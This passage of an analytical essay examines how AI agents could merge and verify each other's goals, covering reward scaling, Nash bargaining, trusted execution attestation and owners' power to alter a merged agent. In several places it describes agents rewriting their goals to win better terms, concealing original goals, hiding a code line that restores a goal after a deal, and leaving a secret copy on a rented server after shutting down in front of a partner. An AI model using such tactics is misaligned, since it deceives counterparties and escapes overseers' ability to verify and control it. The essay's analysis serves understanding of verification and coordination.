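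The rewards (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 10) describe the same goal, but averaging the second equally with (1, 0, 0) gives C ten times as much reward as A. Proving that the planner's code contains a 10 is therefore no evidence that the planner cares more about C. Before merging, the partners have to agree on a common scale, such as one that sets each agent's worst outcome at 0 and its best at 1. This scale is a convention, and no proof about either agent can show that it is the fair one.

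### When there is no utility function to average

A neural network agent may have no explicit utility function to include in the average. Building the new agent together doesn't solve this, because the partners still have to decide what to write in its specification.

A merger can't use just any reward function that fits the old agent's behaviour. Both (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 2) fit the planner's policy, and on a scale from 0 to 1 the second becomes (0, 0.5, 1). Suppose the planner gets a weight of 0.6 in a merger with an agent whose rewards are (0, 1, 0), and that agent gets the remaining 0.4. The combined rewards are (0, 0.4, 0.6) with the planner's first function and (0, 0.7, 0.6) with its second, so the choice of function changes which outcome the merged agent prefers.

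| Rewards ascribed to the planner | Rewards of the new agent | Where the new agent settles |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | C |
| (0, 0.5, 1) | (0, 0.7, 0.6) | B |

The two ascriptions agree about everything the planner does in the three rooms, but they produce new agents that settle in different places.

The partners may not need to write a network's goal as a formula. They could isolate the part of each network that scores outcomes, and train a new network to maximise a weighted average of the two scores. This requires each network to have such a part and to be guided by it. The CoinRun agent's critic looked like a suitable part, but its values didn't match what the agent did. The scoring might also be too entangled with the rest of the network to separate.

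The partners could instead negotiate over outcomes and train a successor on the compromise, without writing down either of the old goals. Each would then judge the successor by whether it likes what the successor does. But they would need to understand the successor's goal from its weights or conduct, which is the same problem they had with each other.

Agents with readable goals may have an advantage in merging. Royal marriages once joined countries partly because a monarch's interests were simpler than a whole population's, and a company that aims to maximise its shareholders' returns is easier to buy than one with many purposes. If merging brings large benefits, other agents will be under pressure to simplify their goals so that they can merge too. They might do so before they understand what they want. The proof would then be correct, but the merged agent would pursue a poor substitute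 for their original goals.

### A goal adopted for the negotiation

An agent can also change its goal to get better terms. Suppose the partners have 100 units of storage to divide, and neither gets anything if they fail to agree. They follow John Nash's 1950 rule and choose the split that maximises the product of their gains. This rule has the advantage that multiplying either agent's utility by 10 doesn't change the result.

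If each agent values every unit equally, and the lorry agent gets x units, the product is x(100 − x). This is largest when x is 50, so they get 50 each.

Now suppose that before the negotiation the lorry agent rewrites itself to value only the units above 40. It regards 40 units as no better than none, and 41 as a gain of 1. For splits that give it more than 40, the product is now (x − 40)(100 − x).

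| Lorry agent's units | Warehouse agent's units | Product with the original goal | Product with the rewritten goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 500 |
| 60 | 40 | 2,400 | 800 |
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 | 900 |
| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 800 |

The lorry agent gets 70 units and the warehouse agent gets 30. The lorry agent hasn't lied, and a proof that it values only units above 40 would be correct. The warehouse agent still loses 20 units, because the proof doesn't cover why the lorry agent has this goal.

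The lorry agent gets the same terms as it would with a rival offer of 40 units, although it gives up nothing by accepting the deal. An agent with a real offer can reasonably expect more because accepting means giving up those 40 units.

Better verification can make this tactic more effective. If the partners couldn't inspect each other, the warehouse agent could dismiss the lorry agent's claim as a bluff. An agent that can prove its goals has a reason to adopt a goal that it would benefit from proving.

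The tactic has limits. A lorry agent that values only units above 40 would still rather have 50 than nothing, so a warehouse agent that abandons the product rule and insists on an equal split should get it. A lorry agent that values only units above 60 gains nothing from an equal split, so its threat to walk away is real. But if both agents rewrite themselves this way, no split of 100 units gives each more than 60, and they will fail to agree, although they could have had 50 each.

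The rewritten goal can also lead to choices that are worse by the lorry agent's original goal. Suppose the merged agent can exchange the lorry agent's 70 units for a coin toss between 120 units and nothing. Under the rewritten goal, the 70 units are worth 30 and the toss is worth half of 80, or 40, so an agent with this goal takes the toss. Under the original goal, the toss is worth only 60 units, so the lorry agent loses 10. It might try to avoid such losses by adding a line of code that restores the original goal after the deal, but a partner reading the code could find that line.

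### Looking for the original goal

To remove the incentive to make such changes, the partners could base the terms on the goals they had before the negotiation. They might find these in training records or by reconstructing how each agent was probably trained. The new agent would then treat the lorry agent as valuing every unit equally, no matter how it has rewritten itself, and the split would return to 50 each. This works best as a deterrent, because a lorry agent that has already rewritten itself to value only units above 60 won't accept 50 even if the other agent discovers its earlier goal.

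An agent's earlier behaviour might also help, especially behaviour from when it was less able to deceive. But if its behaviour has changed since then, the agent may have sincerely changed its goal, or it may have become better at hiding the old one. An agent about as capable as its partner can put as much effort into concealing its goal as the partner puts into finding it.

Building the new agent together seems useful even if the partners have to discover each other's original goals by other means, because it binds both sides to the terms. A sceptic could argue that partners who can discover each other's real goals don't need to build a new agent to prove them, and that building one won't help other partners set fair terms. But knowing that the lorry agent wants storage doesn't stop it from breaking a promise to share it.

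Choosing a cutoff date is harder. If only goals held before the talks count, an agent that expects to negotiate one day has a reason to rewrite itself early. A developer could even train an agent from the start to value only units above 40. Perfect records would then show that this was always its goal, and the partner would have to examine the developer's motives instead. The partners may decide, as a rule of fair bargaining, to ignore any minimum that isn't backed by a real alternative, but that wouldn't establish what the agent's goals are.

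Agents might also develop ways to open their internals to each other, with each doing so only if the other does. An answer in *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, an online discussion, compares this to an airport checkpoint. The checkpoint's designers only have to make smuggling a weapon hard enough that leaving it at home is the better choice, which doesn't require them to be cleverer than every passenger. Another participant replies that a passenger knows roughly how the staff will search and that being caught means going to jail, whereas an agent facing an adversary may have no idea what the other will do and could be destroyed if it misjudges.

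Even complete openness would not prevent the tactic in the storage example. The lorry agent would willingly reveal its internals, because they contain the goal it wants its partner to see.

### Code shown and code run

So far the partners have been reading the code they were given. That can't establish which code a machine is running, because that is a fact about the physical world. The usual evidence comes from a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor where a program runs isolated from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) gives the everyday examples of phones, which use such areas for biometric checks, and cloud companies, which rent them to customers.

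When the planner starts, the protected area computes a short fingerprint of the code and data it loads. Changing even one character gives a different fingerprint. The processor uses a secret key to sign a report containing the fingerprint, and the manufacturer vouches for that key. The partner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the code it has read. If the rewards are in a separate file, the fingerprint must cover that file too, or the warehouse agent could move the 1 from C to A without changing the fingerprint.

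*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a successful check as evidence that the machine was launched with approved software in a genuine protected environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the manufacturer built the environment, whether the list of approved fingerprints is current, and how far the partner trusts the manufacturer. A thief who extracted a processor's secret key could sign false reports, so any proof about the agent must assume that the manufacturer is honest and competent.

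Digital credentials are weaker evidence. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) warns that an agent can present valid credentials while running a compromised model on a tampered-with machine. Attestation addresses this gap, and *AI Identity* describes two extensions that would help in a merger. CrossGuard lets protected areas on Intel and AMD processors attest to each other, so the partners don't need the same supplier. SVIP provides evidence that a particular model produced a particular output, which would help a partner check that nobody has substituted another language model partway through a negotiation.

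#### Other copies

Attestation can show that a machine is running the agreed program, but it can't rule out that another machine is running a different one. The warehouse agent could hand over its warehouses, shut down in front of the lorry agent, and leave a copy of itself on a rented server. That copy would still know the lorry agent's routes and the passwords to any accounts that nobody had listed.

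*How could AIs see each other's source code?* suggests using up the other side's spare computing power. If the warehouse agent has 1,000 processors and the agreed program needs 600, the lorry agent can set it puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, which should keep the other 400 busy. This works only if the lorry agent knows about all 1,000 processors. Even then, if the warehouse agent has secretly found a way to solve the puzzles twice as fast, it has 200 processors free. An agent that uses all its spare computing power on puzzles is also less able to defend itself, so it would probably accept such a demand only for a short time or from a much stronger partner.

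Verifying a new agent built on neutral ground is easier than auditing a partner's premises. Both partners can inspect the empty machines, watch the agreed program being installed, and control the site equally. This supports Dai's view that a new agent is easier to verify than an old one. But watching the construction doesn't show that the old agents have shut down everywhere, or that neither has secretly built another successor. A hidden successor may matter little if the merged agent holds nearly all the assets, but it matters more if the partners were wrong about what each of them owned.

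#### Later changes

A fingerprint taken at launch can't show what happens afterwards. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) cites Kil and colleagues, who argued that attestation should cover a program's changing state while it runs. The paper's own system, AEGIS, instead checks whether an AI agent's observed actions obey constraints derived from its authorised job, and looks for patterns across several agents on the same computer cluster. This would catch some agents that had changed since launch, but the partner would again be relying on evidence about behaviour.

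The partners can prove that no line of the new agent's code changes its rewards, but its owners may still be able to change them from outside. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that this could prevent some mergers. If people can shut down or alter an AI and its successors, he says, that AI seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't accept the same control.

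Suppose the warehouse agent's owner keeps the power to change the merged agent's goal. The owner could use it the day after the merger, and the lorry agent would have given its lorries to that owner. The partners could require both owners to approve any change, but then neither owner could correct a dangerous mistake without the other's consent. Removing the power would make the merged agent's goal easier to guarantee, but nobody could then correct it.

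### What the evidence could support

An agent preparing for a deal could offer five kinds of evidence, some of which it could put in the form of a proof.

| What the agent shows | What this would establish | Main weakness | Deals it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | This machine launched the agreed program | Other copies may exist, and the program may change after launch | None by itself, but every deal that relies on a proof about code needs it |
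| Conduct | The program obeys stated rules in every situation the proof covers | The partners have to foresee what they will need | Fixed exchanges, bans on named actions, and short contracts with a safe exit |
| Optimality for a stated utility in a stated model | The program's choices are the best ones for that utility if the model is right | The model may be false, or its terms may not refer to what the partner thinks | Open-ended work, and checking the new agent in a merger |
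| An inner representation | A component represents an outcome and directs the agent towards it | In a large network, the tests cover few cases and can't exclude other goals | Adapting an agent to a new job, or copying its goal into another agent |
| Training history | These data and this training code produced the agent, and its recorded goal has or hasn't changed | Records can be incomplete, and a developer may have chosen the goal to bargain well | Setting the terms of a merger, together with evidence about the present goal |
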